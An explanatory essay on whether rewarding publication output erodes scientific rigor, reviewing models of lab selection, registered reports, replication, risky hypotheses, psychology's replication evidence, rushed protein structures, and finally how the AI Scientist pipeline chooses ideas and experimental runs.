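In a registered report, researchers submit their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan for review before they collect data. If reviewers find that the study can answer a worthwhile question, the journal promises to publish it whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. The format rewards negative results as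 much as positive ones, but only after reviewers have approved the design. The extra stage of review also makes studies take longer to start, which in Tiokhin and colleagues' model favors larger samples.

Registered reports contain far fewer positive results than ordinary papers. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. They think that less publication bias, less inflation of false-positive rates, or both, plausibly explain part of the gap.

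More recent comparisons also find less support for hypotheses in registered reports than in ordinary papers, though the size of the gap varies a lot. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, found this after matching each of 170 registered reports, mostly from psychology and health, with two ordinary papers. In sport and exercise science, Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, found support for 70% of first hypotheses in registered reports and 86% in ordinary papers from the same journals and years. For all hypotheses, the figures were 54% and 79%. They could find only ten registered reports, so the comparison of first hypotheses is weak evidence by itself.

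Fewer positive results need not mean more careful work. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, or for repeating findings they suspect are wrong. Parapsychology partly avoids this problem, at least for readers who think psychic effects don't exist. Wiseman and colleagues (2019), in *Registered reports*, examined papers from a parapsychology journal that had registered some of its studies early on. In the unregistered papers, 28.4% of statistical tests were significant, compared with 8.4% in the registered ones. If every hypothesis was false, honest testing at the usual threshold should produce significant results about 5% of the time. The registered figure is compatible with 5%, given its margin of error (4.0% to 16.8%), but the unregistered figure is not.

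Ratings by other scientists are more direct evidence of rigor. In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers evaluated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for the rigor of their methods and analysis, and about equal for novelty and creativity. The Center for Open Science, which runs an initiative to promote the format, notes that the study was observational. The registered reports may have been rated higher because more careful researchers are more willing to register.

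Preregistration seems to do less when the journal hasn't committed in advance to publishing the results. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker and colleagues compared psychology studies that had won a preregistration prize or badge with similar studies that had not been preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power analysis, but their share of positive results was no lower. Perhaps authors still had an incentive to get positive results, or journals still rejected negative ones. The larger samples fit the idea that start-up costs favor bigger studies, although the same pattern would appear if conscientious researchers were more likely to preregister.

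The 44% figure also raises a doubt about the models. With a power of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, a field would get 44% positive results if about 46% of its hypotheses were true, far above the 10% that Smaldino and colleagues assume. Positive and negative results would then be about equally reliable, at 94% and 92%. This estimate is rough, because registered reports may test unusually safe hypotheses and researchers may still have some freedom to steer the results. But if it is close to right for ordinary research, the argument that negative results are more reliable applies to fewer fields than Pollanen's example suggests.

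### A boom in cheap replications

Replications seem safer to reward, since their purpose is to check earlier results. In the 2016 model, each replication earned half a point, and Smaldino and McElreath reported that replications never became common. Kohrt and colleagues rebuilt the model from its written description, without looking at the original code, and got a very different result.

The original program mistakenly used the starting rate of 1%, instead of the rate each lab had inherited, to determine whether a lab would run a replication or test a new hypothesis. A lab's replication rate could therefore mutate but could not affect its score. The average rate crept upward only because mutations could not take a lab's rate below zero but had plenty of room to raise it.

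With the mistake corrected, the share of studies that were replications rose to nearly 100% after about 730,000 rounds and then fell again. Effort collapsed as it had in the original, and the false-positive rate rose to 0.67.

The points awarded for each kind of study explain why the boom in replication began and ended. At an effort of 75, one new study in eight comes out positive, so a new study earns 0.125 points on average. A replication earns 0.5 whatever it finds, four times as much. Labs therefore turn to replication, where care earns nothing extra, and effort falls as it did under heavy replication in Stewart and Plotkin's model. If we ignore the rare penalties for findings that fail to replicate, a new study earns more than a replication once effort drops below about 3.6, and labs then return to new hypotheses. Kohrt and colleagues conclude that the replications caused the initial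 decline in effort.

Careless replications are also poor checks. McElreath and Smaldino found that even error-prone replications help, as long as a true hypothesis is more likely to pass one than to fail it. But they may help very little. At an effort of 75, a positive finding has a 64% chance of being true, and one successful replication raises that to 97%. At an effort of 3.6, where the boom ends, a finding has a 16% chance of being true, and a successful replication by an equally lax lab raises that only to 25%. The number of replications would therefore have been a misleading measure of the field's quality, because it was highest when replications had lost most of their value as checks.

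Kohrt and colleagues found the mistake by doing a more demanding replication. Rerunning the original code would have been quicker, but it would have reproduced the wrong curve. They doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught the mistake either, and reviewers may not check the code at all. Tiokhin says that no reviewer checked the code for the 2021 model, so the modelers hired outsiders to do it.

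### When a reward selects the cheapest study

In these models, rewarding negative results or replications fails to favor careful work because a reward that doesn't depend on quality favors the studies that take the least effort. These can be negative results from a handful of observations or replications by a lab that has stopped being careful.

This does not always hold, however. In the 2019 model, publishing all negative results did not favor careless labs, because a careless study there takes as many resources as a careful one. In the table above, when set-up takes many resources and negative results earn a reward of 0.1, labs do best with 35 observations and 91% power, even though nobody checks their power. This is because the other 0.9 points still depend on a positive result, which a larger sample makes more likely. So a flat reward does most damage when careless studies take far fewer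 resources than careful ones and little else in a researcher's reward depends on doing the work well. The replications in Kohrt and colleagues' simulation met both conditions.

A quality requirement does not always solve the problem, because the reward also has to be large enough. Suppose that replications in the 2016 model earned their half point only if the lab's effort was at least 75. A lab at that threshold starts a study in five rounds out of eight, so it would earn about 0.31 points per round by replicating full-time. If its effort slipped a little, it would lose the reward and earn about 0.08 from new studies, so small lapses would not spread. But a lab that dropped straight to the minimum effort would earn 0.68. To beat that, a careful replication would have to be worth about 1.1 points, slightly more than a new discovery, and few hiring committees value replications that highly.

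Nobody has yet shown that flat rewards for negative results reduce sample sizes in real studies. Researchers could test this by comparing journals that accept sound work regardless of its results, such as *PLOS ONE* and *PeerJ*, with journals that also require a minimum statistical power. If the models are right, sample sizes should fall in the first group relative to the second as negative results gain prestige, especially where studies require few resources to start.

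A second test would follow researchers' careers, because registered reports can change which methods spread only if the people who write them get jobs and train students. O'Mahony found few differences in citations between registered reports and ordinary papers, which suggests that choosing the format does not obviously reduce an author's citations. But within both groups, papers with more positive results were cited more. Employers who count citations will therefore still favor labs that get positive results, even if journals promise to publish negative ones.

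## Whether testing riskier hypotheses helps or hurts rigor

A lab that needs positive results can get them by testing only ideas that are almost certain to be true. Funders complain about this caution, and the US National Institutes of Health runs grants meant to counter it. But the labs in Stewart and Plotkin's model stay rigorous by looking for hypotheses that are likely to be true, so the researchers' advice seems to favor the same caution.

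Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "risky". A hypothesis is risky if it is unlikely to be true, meaning it has a low base rate, while a project is risky if it may produce nothing, even though success would be very valuable. The search for gravitational waves was risky in the second sense, because most physicists expected the waves to exist but no instrument might have been sensitive enough to detect them. A lab that tests far-fetched ideas with loose methods takes mainly the first kind of risk. Its hypotheses are probably false, but its researchers' careers are fairly safe because they will get positive results anyway.

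### What a low base rate does

Suppose a careful lab and a lax lab each test 1,000 hypotheses with a power of 0.8. The careful lab's false-positive rate is 0.05, and the lax lab's is 0.2.

| Base rate | Careful lab: positive results | Careful lab: false discovery rate | Lax lab: positive results | Lax lab: false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 | 86% | 206 | 96% |
| 10% | 125 | 36% | 260 | 69% |
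| 25% | 238 | 16% | 350 | 43% |

The careful lab uses the same methods in every row, so a high false discovery rate does not prove that a field is sloppy. The field may be testing hypotheses that are unlikely to be true. When only 1% of hypotheses are true, the careful lab would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0045, roughly one-eleventh of its current rate, to bring its false discovery rate back to 36%.

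Riskier hypotheses also appeal more to the lax lab. If the careful lab switches from hypotheses with a 10% chance of being true to ones with a 1% chance, it loses more than half of its positive results, so a surprising finding would have to earn about 2.2 times as much credit to compensate. The lax lab loses only a fifth of its positive results and needs 1.26 times as much credit. If journals offer an amount between those figures, only the lax labs will pursue surprising claims.

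When few of the hypotheses being tested are true, researchers may also have reason to run smaller studies. *A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility* (Braganza, 2019) calculates the sample size that maximizes a researcher's grant income minus the cost of collecting data. In one example, each publication pays for 200 pairs of observations, only positive results get published, and real effects are half a standard deviation in size. A study needs 64 pairs for 80% power. If one hypothesis in five is true, a study of that size has a 20% chance of a positive result, so on average it earns enough for only 40 pairs. A study with four pairs, the model's minimum, earns enough for about 12, mostly through false positives. The four-pair study remains the most profitable choice until about a third of hypotheses are true. Higher income per publication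 can make larger samples worthwhile even when fewer hypotheses are true.

### Why a field may still want long shots

A field that tested only what it already believed would publish reliable findings but learn very little. A field can also test riskier hypotheses and remove most of the false positives through replication. If an equally careful lab repeats the tests behind the 58 positive results in the first row of the table, about six true findings and two or three false ones will pass both tests. This lowers the false discovery rate from 86% to 28% with 6% more work. However, selection on output gives labs little reason to do these replications.

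Reproducible results can be a sign of a poor search. In the simulations in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, populations dominated by researchers who search the full range of possible models find the true one quickly, but their results reproduce less often. When a type of researcher with a more restricted strategy dominates, results are highly reproducible but the population discovers little, because it keeps comparing wrong models that are easy to tell apart and selecting the same one.

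Risky work is also overrepresented among science's biggest successes. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) found that highly cited articles in biomedicine and chemistry, and articles by prize winners, used rare and risky strategies more often than other articles. But we can learn little from these successes about how risky projects usually turn out. The same study found that scientists take more risks than they would if they wanted only to maximize citations, which suggests that the average risky project earns fewer citations than a safer one would.

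### When risky labs get copied

Risk-taking can spread even if it doesn't pay on average. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, shows this with a version of the 2016 model in which labs differ in their attitude to risk instead of their effort. Each of 100 labs starts out as either safe or risky, with equal probability. A safe lab succeeds in 80% of rounds and earns one point of credit each time. A risky lab earns between 2 and 20 points for a success, depending on the simulation, but succeeds less often. Its success rate is

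max(0, *cx*² − 0.02)

where *x* is a random number between 0 and 1 that differs from lab to lab, and *c*, which runs from 0.1 to 0.4, sets how promising risky work is in general. Low success rates are common, and between a quarter and a half of risky labs never succeed at all. As in the 2016 model, the program usually copies the most successful of ten randomly chosen labs.

With a *c* of 0.2 and 10 points per success, the average risky lab earns 0.5 points a round, compared with 0.8 for a safe lab, yet risky labs took over as often as safe ones. By O'Connor's formula, about 29% of risky labs earn more than a safe lab, and the best earn 1.8 points a round. Those few labs get copied, and the failures of the rest make no difference. Risky labs took over every time when the reward per success approached 16 points, the level at which the two averages are equal.

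Stronger competition helped risky labs too. When the program compared more labs before picking one to copy, only the very best performers had successors, and more of those were risky. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had suggested that severe competition for jobs makes science more conservative. O'Connor thinks this may hold for individuals' choices but not for selection between labs, and warns against reading too much into the result. The model ignores the fact that young researchers often need publications quickly.

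A risky lab's success may be hard to pass on. A student of an economist who models household bargaining can build a similar model, but nobody expects Einstein's students to repeat his success. O'Connor therefore varied the chance that a new risky lab inherits its parent's success rate instead of drawing a new one. With a reward of 7 points, risky labs did better the more reliably students inherited the rate. Safe labs tended to take over when students rarely inherited it, because only about 18% of risky labs earn more than a safe lab at that reward, so most students who draw a new rate do worse than their safe rivals.

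Larger rewards can overcome this handicap. The even split at a reward of 10 points and the complete win near 16 both came from simulations in which students inherited none of their parent lab's success rate. Inheritance matters most when the reward for a breakthrough is large but not enormous.

O'Connor's model has no false findings, so it cannot show what happens to rigor. To combine it roughly with the table above, suppose that every lab except the safe ones tests one hypothesis per round with a base rate of 1%, and that any positive result earns 7 points. The careful lab earns about 0.4 points a round, half as much as a safe lab, while the lax lab earns 1.44. With a *c* of 0.2, even the best risky lab earns only 1.26 at that reward, although with a *c* of 0.4 it could earn 2.66. The lax lab's students can also repeat its success, because a lax method is much easier to teach than a revolutionary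 idea. If institutions reward surprising results without checking them, selection can favor careless labs over both cautious and bold ones.

### Review before and after the work

Researchers also consider reviewers when choosing how much risk to take. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) compare review of finished work, which most journals use, with review of proposals, which most funders use. They assume that a study is valuable if it changes what scientists believe.

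In their example, 70% of a field is convinced that Mars has no life and 30% is equally convinced that it does. A definitive experiment is worth 1 to each scientist whose mind it changes and 0 to everyone else. A researcher who believes in Martian life expects to surprise 70% of the field, so the experiment has a value of 0.7 to that researcher if reviewers judge the result. To a skeptic it is worth 0.3. Now suppose that reviewers judge the proposal. If they think only about what they themselves will learn, they value it at zero, because each of them expects the result to confirm what they already believe. If they think about the whole field, their average valuation is

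(0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.42

Reviewing the proposal therefore reduces the experiment's value to the researcher with the unpopular view from 0.7 to at most 0.42. Researchers who disagree with their field can benefit from that disagreement only once they have results. Even then, they do best to avoid questions the field considers settled, because reviewers will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke.

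Several studies of funding fit this picture. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave reviewers mock evaluations of proposals and found that a proposal's risks predicted the reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that funders renew risky grants markedly less often than less risky ones, especially in novel areas and for novice investigators. Averaging reviewers' scores, as agencies typically do, may add to the problem. In *Choose Your Moments*, an experiment with biomedical researchers, participants preferred to fund projects that divided reviewers.

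Journals decide whether to accept registered reports before the work is done, so Gross and Bergstrom expect these reports to favor less risky questions as well. In one version of their model, reviewers most favor questions on which they consider both answers equally likely. An estimated 46% or so of the hypotheses in psychology's registered reports were true, which is close to even odds, but the estimate is too rough to be strong evidence.

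This model leaves out a drawback of reviewing research after it is done. In the model, everyone agrees on what each result means, and nobody runs a careless test. If reviewers cannot tell how carefully a lab worked, rewarding results that change people's minds also rewards surprising results that are false.

### Why a failed gamble earns nothing

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) explains why scientific communities usually don't reward good attempts that fail, although doing so could protect risk-takers. When a project produces nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher took a worthwhile risk or did very little work. In the paper's model, "effort" means hard work, not care in avoiding false positives.

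A researcher in their main example chooses an effort *e* and a risk *r*, both between 0 and 1. The chance of a publishable result is *e*(1 − *r*), and publishable results have an average value of *r*, so expected scientific output is

*er*(1 − *r*)

Output is highest, at 0.25, when researchers work at full effort and take a risk of one half. If the community could see effort, it could reward everyone who worked hard equally, whatever they found, and nobody would have a reason to avoid risk. Because it sees only results, it has to reward publications more than failures, or people would stop working, but this also pushes them toward safe projects. The community could make them willing to take risks again with very large rewards for major discoveries, but researchers dislike staking their livelihoods on luck. The reward system that suits them best yields an output of about 0.203, 19% below the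 maximum.

Gross and Bergstrom's proof that researchers take too little risk covers only the case where effort affects the chance of publication but not the value of what gets published. They also assume that all researchers are alike and attempt a single study each, whereas real scientists can mix safe and risky projects. Their main point probably holds without these simplifications, and it implies that visible rigor makes risk easier to bear. If an institution can see how well a researcher carried out a study, it can reward the researcher even when the study fails. Registered reports provide some of this protection by guaranteeing publication of a negative result, which makes a project's payoff less uncertain, but they also discourage hypotheses that reviewers think unlikely.

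### Stricter tests with more reward for novelty

Higginson and Munafò recommended giving less weight to novel findings. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *The world of research has gone berserk*, reach a different conclusion with a model in which researchers choose both the base rate of their hypotheses and the power of their studies. Researchers put more resources into the combinations that yield more publications. Journals publish only positive results, and a positive result on a hypothesis with base rate *b* gets published with probability

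(1 − *b*)^*m*

where a higher *m* means that journals care more about novelty. A breakthrough is a true published finding whose hypothesis had less than a 5% chance of being true.

If nothing else changes, rewarding novelty makes the literature less reliable. In a field where setting up a study takes as many resources as collecting 500 observations, raising *m* from 1 to 6 lowers the share of published findings that are true from 84% to 48% and more than quadruples the number of breakthroughs. The results look better if journals also lower the threshold for statistical significance from 0.05 to 0.005. Breakthroughs in the table are scaled so that the first policy equals 100.

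| Policy | Published findings that are true | Breakthroughs | Studies that get published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.05, *m* = 3 | 66% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Threshold 0.005, *m* = 3 | 97% | 34 | 4.2% |
| Threshold 0.005, *m* = 6 | 93% | 72 | 2.2% |

The stricter threshold alone reduces the number of breakthroughs by two thirds, partly because researchers switch to safer hypotheses. If journals also value novelty more, safer hypotheses lead to fewer publications, so researchers are more inclined to increase statistical power instead. When setting up a study takes only as many resources as collecting 100 observations, asking for adequate power and more novelty together raises reliability from 53% to 64% and the number of breakthroughs by 10%.

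Far fewer studies get published under these combined policies, which may be hard for researchers to accept. The model also assumes that journals control the false-positive rate. Researchers in the model can run small studies, but they cannot drop inconvenient data or try several analyses until one gives a positive result. A larger reward for novelty would make these practices more tempting, and the lax lab in the first table shows how much a lab can gain from them.

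### Probable to whom?

Stewart and Plotkin's advice is compatible with testing risky hypotheses. Labs in their model stayed rigorous because they would pick worse hypotheses if they slacked off, not because a high share of hypotheses were true. In the worked example, only about 22% of the hypotheses that careful labs chose were true.

A hypothesis can also seem much more likely to the lab that developed it than to everyone else. Suppose theoretical work has convinced a lab that an idea has a 25% chance of being true, while colleagues who have not done that work put it at 1%. By testing the idea, the lab follows Stewart and Plotkin's advice and could also surprise its field, which makes the study attractive when reviewers judge finished work. Risk and rigor support each other in this case, but they conflict when the lab also thinks the idea is unlikely and a surprising result brings credit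 before anyone has checked it.

Reviewers can align rewards with rigor by demanding stronger evidence for less likely claims, provided they know how each lab works. If they initially give a claim a 1% chance of being true, a positive result should raise that to only 4% if it comes from the lax lab, and to 14% if it comes from the careful one. A positive result from a third lab, with the same power but a false-positive rate of 0.0045, should raise it to 64%. If reviewers based credit on these changes in belief, they would reward rigor most for the boldest claims. But if they cannot tell the three labs apart, they will give each the same credit for a surprising result, and the lax lab will produce the most surprising results.

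## Whether methods in human science have decayed

A model can show that selection on output would erode rigor, but not that it has. That is hard to check because published papers don't directly show the two most informative rates, which are how many tested hypotheses are true and how often false ones come out positive. Researchers have instead tracked what they can measure, such as sample sizes, p-values and the share of findings that replicate. Most of this evidence comes from psychology.

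### Fifty years of low power

Smaldino and McElreath published their model together with a review of statistical power. They took 25 surveys of power from two meta-analyses and found 19 more among papers that cited one of those meta-analyses. The 44 surveys cover work in the social and behavioral sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, meaning a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. The year explained about 0.1% of the variation in power between surveys, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen had called in 1962 for larger studies and many others repeated the call.

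A different method gives nearly the same average power. Schneck (2023), in *Are most published research findings false?*, used software to extract 487,996 test results from 35,515 articles published in American Psychological Association journals between 1975 and 2017. Average power was 23% for small effects and 59% for medium ones (0.5 standard deviations).

These figures show that statistical power stayed low, and Smaldino and McElreath claim no more than that. The figures do not show a decline, and the 2016 model does not predict one. In its simulations, efficacy either rises to 1 or stays at 0.8 while effort falls. Efficacy covers the whole process of getting a positive result, so it can be high even in a tiny study. The false-positive rate rises. Researchers could have kept their samples the same size for fifty years while becoming steadily looser about dropping data and choosing between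 analyses, and surveys of power would not have shown it.

Fifty years is also a short time in the model. A simulated lab lasts about 100 rounds, so if a real lab lasts 20 years, 50 years is about 250 rounds. In that time only two or three new labs would differ from their parent lab in effort, usually by about one point out of 100. Real labs already vary far more than that, so selection could act on them much faster, but the model gives no estimate of how fast.

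Higginson and Munafò's model fits the flat trend in statistical power better. It has no generations, and in it an ambitious researcher's best strategy is to run exploratory studies with 10–40% power while rewards stay the same. The match is loose, because calculated power depends heavily on the assumed effect size.

### Larger samples since the replication crisis

Psychology has improved since about 2012, when reports of failed replications began to alarm the field. The psychologist Paul Bogdan reports in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* that the median sample in social psychology was 80–100 people for most of the decade to 2014 and has since risen to about 250. Samples in other areas of psychology are 50–100% larger than they were a decade ago. In a comparison of two equal groups, increasing the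 total sample from 90 to 250 people raises the chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations from about 47% to 88%. The chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 rises only from 16% to 35%.

Other counts show changes in the same direction but of different sizes. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* found that, in one hand-collected sample, the median number of participants per study rose from 145 to 300 in social psychology and from 147 to 267 in developmental psychology. A second sample in the same study showed smaller increases. Schneck's estimates of power start to rise after 2010 and reach 31% for small effects and 68% for medium ones in 2017. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* examined 903 articles and found that the share reporting a power analysis rose from 10% in 2015–16 to 30% in 2020–21.

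The largest study, *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025), collected the p-values from 240,355 psychology articles published between 2004 and 2024. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Bogdan calls a significant p-value "fragile" if it is 0.01 or higher. When there is no effect and the testing is honest, 80% of significant results are fragile, compared with 26% when the effect is real and the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. Over the period, the fragile share fell from 32% to almost 26%, with declines in every area of psychology.

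That does not mean that the average study now has 80% power, because Bogdan counted every p-value in an article's results section, including those for effects that nobody doubted. If half of all significant results came from effects too large to miss and the other half from studies with 40% power, the fragile share would also be 26%. Researchers who know that readers distrust a p-value of 0.04 may also keep adjusting the analysis until they get 0.009. The measure gives some information about reliability, since it predicted the outcomes of 113 replication attempts with 64% accuracy, but tossing a coin would be about 50% accurate.

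Larger samples do not necessarily mean more effort, either. Online platforms have made participants much easier to recruit for some kinds of study, and when each observation takes fewer resources, even a researcher who cares only about publications may collect more. Bogdan notes that memory experiments, which often need many trials and repeat visits, still tend to produce weaker results than personality questionnaires.

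Selection between labs probably did not cause the improvement. The median sample in social psychology more than doubled in about ten years, which is less than one career, so many established researchers must have changed their own habits. Journals pushed some of them to change, and several journals in the review of power analyses have required authors to justify their sample sizes since 2016. Smaldino and McElreath asked for this kind of institutional change, so it does not contradict them, but it counts against any reading of their model in which methods can only get worse while careers depend on publications. The improvement alone does not show that psychology has moved into a new stable state of the kind Stewart and Plotkin describe. It would be good evidence of such a state if samples stayed large after journals dropped their requirements.

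### Half of findings replicate

In the early 2010s, a team that repeated 100 psychology studies matched the original results 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). The newest large project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covers more fields. It repeated tests of 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. A replication counted as successful if it found a significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49% of papers replicated, counting each paper once, and 55% of claims did. Twelve other definitions of success gave rates between 29% and 75%.

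The two projects sampled different fields and papers, so the difference between 39% and 49% does not show progress. Within the newer project, the replication rate showed no significant trend by year of publication, but 164 papers are too few to detect a modest one. If they were split into an earlier and a later half, the two rates would have to differ by about 15 percentage points to reach significance.

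We can compare the level of the rate with the 2016 model. Suppose that one hypothesis in ten is true, as in the model, and that a careful lab with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 repeats positive findings from labs at different levels of effort.

| Effort of the original labs | False discovery rate | Findings that replicate |
|---|---|---|
| 75 (the model's starting point) | 36% | 53% |
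| 15 | 69% | 28% |
| 1 (where effort ends up) | 88% | 14% |

A replication rate of 49% is close to where the model starts and far from where it ends. If the base rate of true hypotheses is 10%, labs in these fields are nowhere near the collapse that the simulations produce. But the base rate may be much higher. The rough estimate from psychology's registered reports suggested 46%, and at that rate labs could have a false-positive rate of 0.48 and still see 49% of their findings replicate. So we can't judge how careful labs are from their replication rate without knowing the base rate.

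Schneck's estimate of the false discovery rate has the same weakness. The 17.7% figure assumes that half of all hypotheses are true and that researchers produced the surplus of barely significant results by adjusting their analyses. If only one in ten hypotheses were true, and true and false hypotheses each came out positive at the same rate as before, the figure would be about 66%.

A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original finding was false. The median effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the original one, but a study just large enough to have that much power for a correlation of 0.25 would have only about a 44% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. Some of the failed replications may therefore have missed real effects that the original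 papers exaggerated. Small studies and a preference for positive results would produce such exaggeration.

### Longer publication lists, but not more output

If rigor has declined because careless labs publish more, output per researcher should have risen. Publication lists have grown, and Smaldino and McElreath took the growth at CNRS as a sign of stronger competition. But Leibel found that the increase disappears or nearly disappears when credit for each paper is divided among its coauthors.

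That result depends on how one divides credit among coauthors. Leibel gives the largest share to the first author and the second largest to the last, who usually heads the lab. On a paper with five authors, they get about 46% and 26%, instead of the 20% each would get from an equal split. The main analysis covers 90,735 researchers whose records matched exactly in two publication databases. Leibel then repeated it in 16 versions for each field, varying the databases, matching rules and ways of sharing credit. The largest version included almost 219,000 researchers. The decline in the life sciences remained, but no field showed a robust increase in output, and the 8% rise in chemistry and materials science disappeared.

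Leibel says the 2016 model assumes that researchers publish more over time. This is better called a prediction, because the model assumes only that labs with more publications get copied more, whatever the average number of publications is. Flat output therefore cannot show that selection is absent.

Leibel's results do limit how much decay selection is likely to have caused. If careless methods spread, more researchers should publish at the higher rate those methods allow, and average output should rise. In the 2016 model, output rises almost ninefold as effort falls from 75 to 1. A rise of 8%, the largest Leibel found, corresponds to a fall in effort only from 75 to about 64, which would raise the false-positive rate from 0.05 to 0.058.

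This argument is incomplete because a paper may now take more work. Leibel cites a study of the life sciences in which articles from 2013 had more figures and much more supplementary material than articles from the early 1990s. If journals demand more experiments per paper, researchers could take less care with each experiment without publishing more papers. The analysis also leaves out psychology, where most of the evidence on power and replication comes from, and all researchers based outside North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The main sample contains only people who published for at least ten years, so it can't show whether those who left science were more careful than those who stayed.

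### Rushed protein structures

The best evidence that competition lowers the quality of research comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how detailed each structure's data are and how well the proposed structure fits them. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these scores, which scientists cannot manipulate, to study 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had deposited before.

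Hill and Stein measured competition by looking for priority races, in which a second team had already deposited a structure of a near-identical protein when the first team's structure became public. This measure misses rivals who gave up early, and researchers act on the threat of a race before they know whether they are in one. Hill and Stein therefore also estimated each protein's potential, the number of citations its structure was expected to earn, from facts known in advance, such as its source organism and how many papers had already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th.

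| | High-potential proteins compared with low-potential ones |
|---|---|
| Chance of a priority race | 3.8 percentage points higher, from a base of about 6% |
| Time from collecting the data to depositing the structure | About two and a half months (11%) shorter |
| Quality | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

The gap in quality might arise because important proteins are harder to work out, but adjusting for protein size reduced it by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary labs with publicly funded groups whose task was to work out as many different structures as possible, and which published papers on only about a fifth of them. Quality fell with potential in these groups too, but much less steeply. After subtracting the trend in these groups, Hill and Stein attribute a drop of 0.4 standard deviations in quality, and finishing more than four months sooner, to competition.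 They regard this as a conservative estimate.

Most of the effect is a response to incentives. When Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lab head, about three quarters of the gap in quality remained, so the same people do worse work when they fear a rival. In a survey experiment across several fields, researchers told that a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. The fear is also exaggerated. According to Kellogg Insight, structural biologists put their chance of being beaten to publication at 27%, when it was about 3%, and overestimated the loss of citations nearly threefold. Rushing of this kind might ease if researchers knew the true odds, whereas selection between labs would not depend on what anyone believes.

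The archive also shows that a field can repair rushed work. Other teams often determine the same structure again, and Hill and Stein find that this eventually recovers most of the lost quality. But it usually requires a completely new experiment, which costs about $120,000, and the total cost since 1971 is an estimated $2.3–6.6 billion. Visible quality scores did not stop researchers from rushing, though they probably made it easier to see which structures needed more work.

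### Nobody has followed the careless labs' students

Selection can erode rigor only if careless labs place more students or attract more imitators than careful ones, and those students and imitators keep using the careless methods. None of the studies described above measures whether this happens. Smaldino and McElreath assume that it does in their model, and they call the available evidence on why weak methods persist "really insufficient".

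Studies support separate parts of the process. Biomedical scientists who go on to lead labs have published more than those who leave, and Dutch doctoral candidates resemble their supervisors in whether they share data. Neither finding shows that the labs with more publications were less careful. Bogdan's data come closer to showing this. Researchers at higher-ranked universities tend to report more fragile p-values, and Smaldino and McElreath cite evidence that a small number of elite universities train most newly hired professors. But a university one standard deviation higher in the ranking has a share of fragile p-values only 0.016 standard deviations higher, and about two thirds of that difference reflects a preference for laborious and subtle topics. Articles with stronger results also now earn slightly more citations and appear more often in leading journals, which would favor careful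 labs.

Animal breeders use a simple formula that shows what researchers would have to measure. The change in a trait per generation is

*R* = *h*²*S*

where *S* is the difference between the parents and the average of their generation, and *h*², called the heritability, is the share of that difference that the offspring inherit. Suppose the labs that train the next generation of scientists are 0.3 standard deviations less rigorous than the average lab, and students inherit 40% of the difference. Rigor then falls by 0.12 standard deviations per generation. Over two generations, a change that small could easily go unnoticed among changes in topics, equipment and journal rules. It could also be outweighed by a single reform like the ones psychology has adopted.

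The Protein Data Bank could supply both numbers for one field. Its quality scores go back decades, and the last author on a paper is usually the head of the lab. Researchers could identify students who later ran their own labs, check whether labs with low scores produced more of them, and compare the students' scores with their supervisors'. They would have to allow for how much competition there was over each protein, because supervisors and students who work on popular proteins would both rush, even if the students hadn't learned to rush from their supervisors.

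## Whether automated pipelines can tell careful work from careless work

An automated research pipeline is easier to study than a community of labs, because anyone with access to its code can see how it chooses which ideas, runs and papers to keep. Such a pipeline can select for rigor only if it scores careful work higher than careless work whose results look just as good.

### How The AI Scientist chooses

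*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system built by Sakana AI and university researchers that carries out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. One version rates its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, then searches the literature and discards ideas that closely resemble published work. None of these ratings measures whether a hypothesis is likely to be true. The novelty filter may lower the base rate of true hypotheses, since well-supported ideas tend to resemble earlier ones.

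A second version explores a branching tree of experiments. It marks a run as "buggy" if the code crashes or if a model that reads images finds fault with the plots. A language model picks which of the remaining runs to build on, based on their performance figures, how training went and how good the plots look. At the end of each stage, a model chooses one run as the starting point for the next. For rigor, the system repeats experiments with different random seeds to see how much the results vary, and another model critiques the code. But a run that performs well because of a mistake can still be chosen if the critique misses the mistake.

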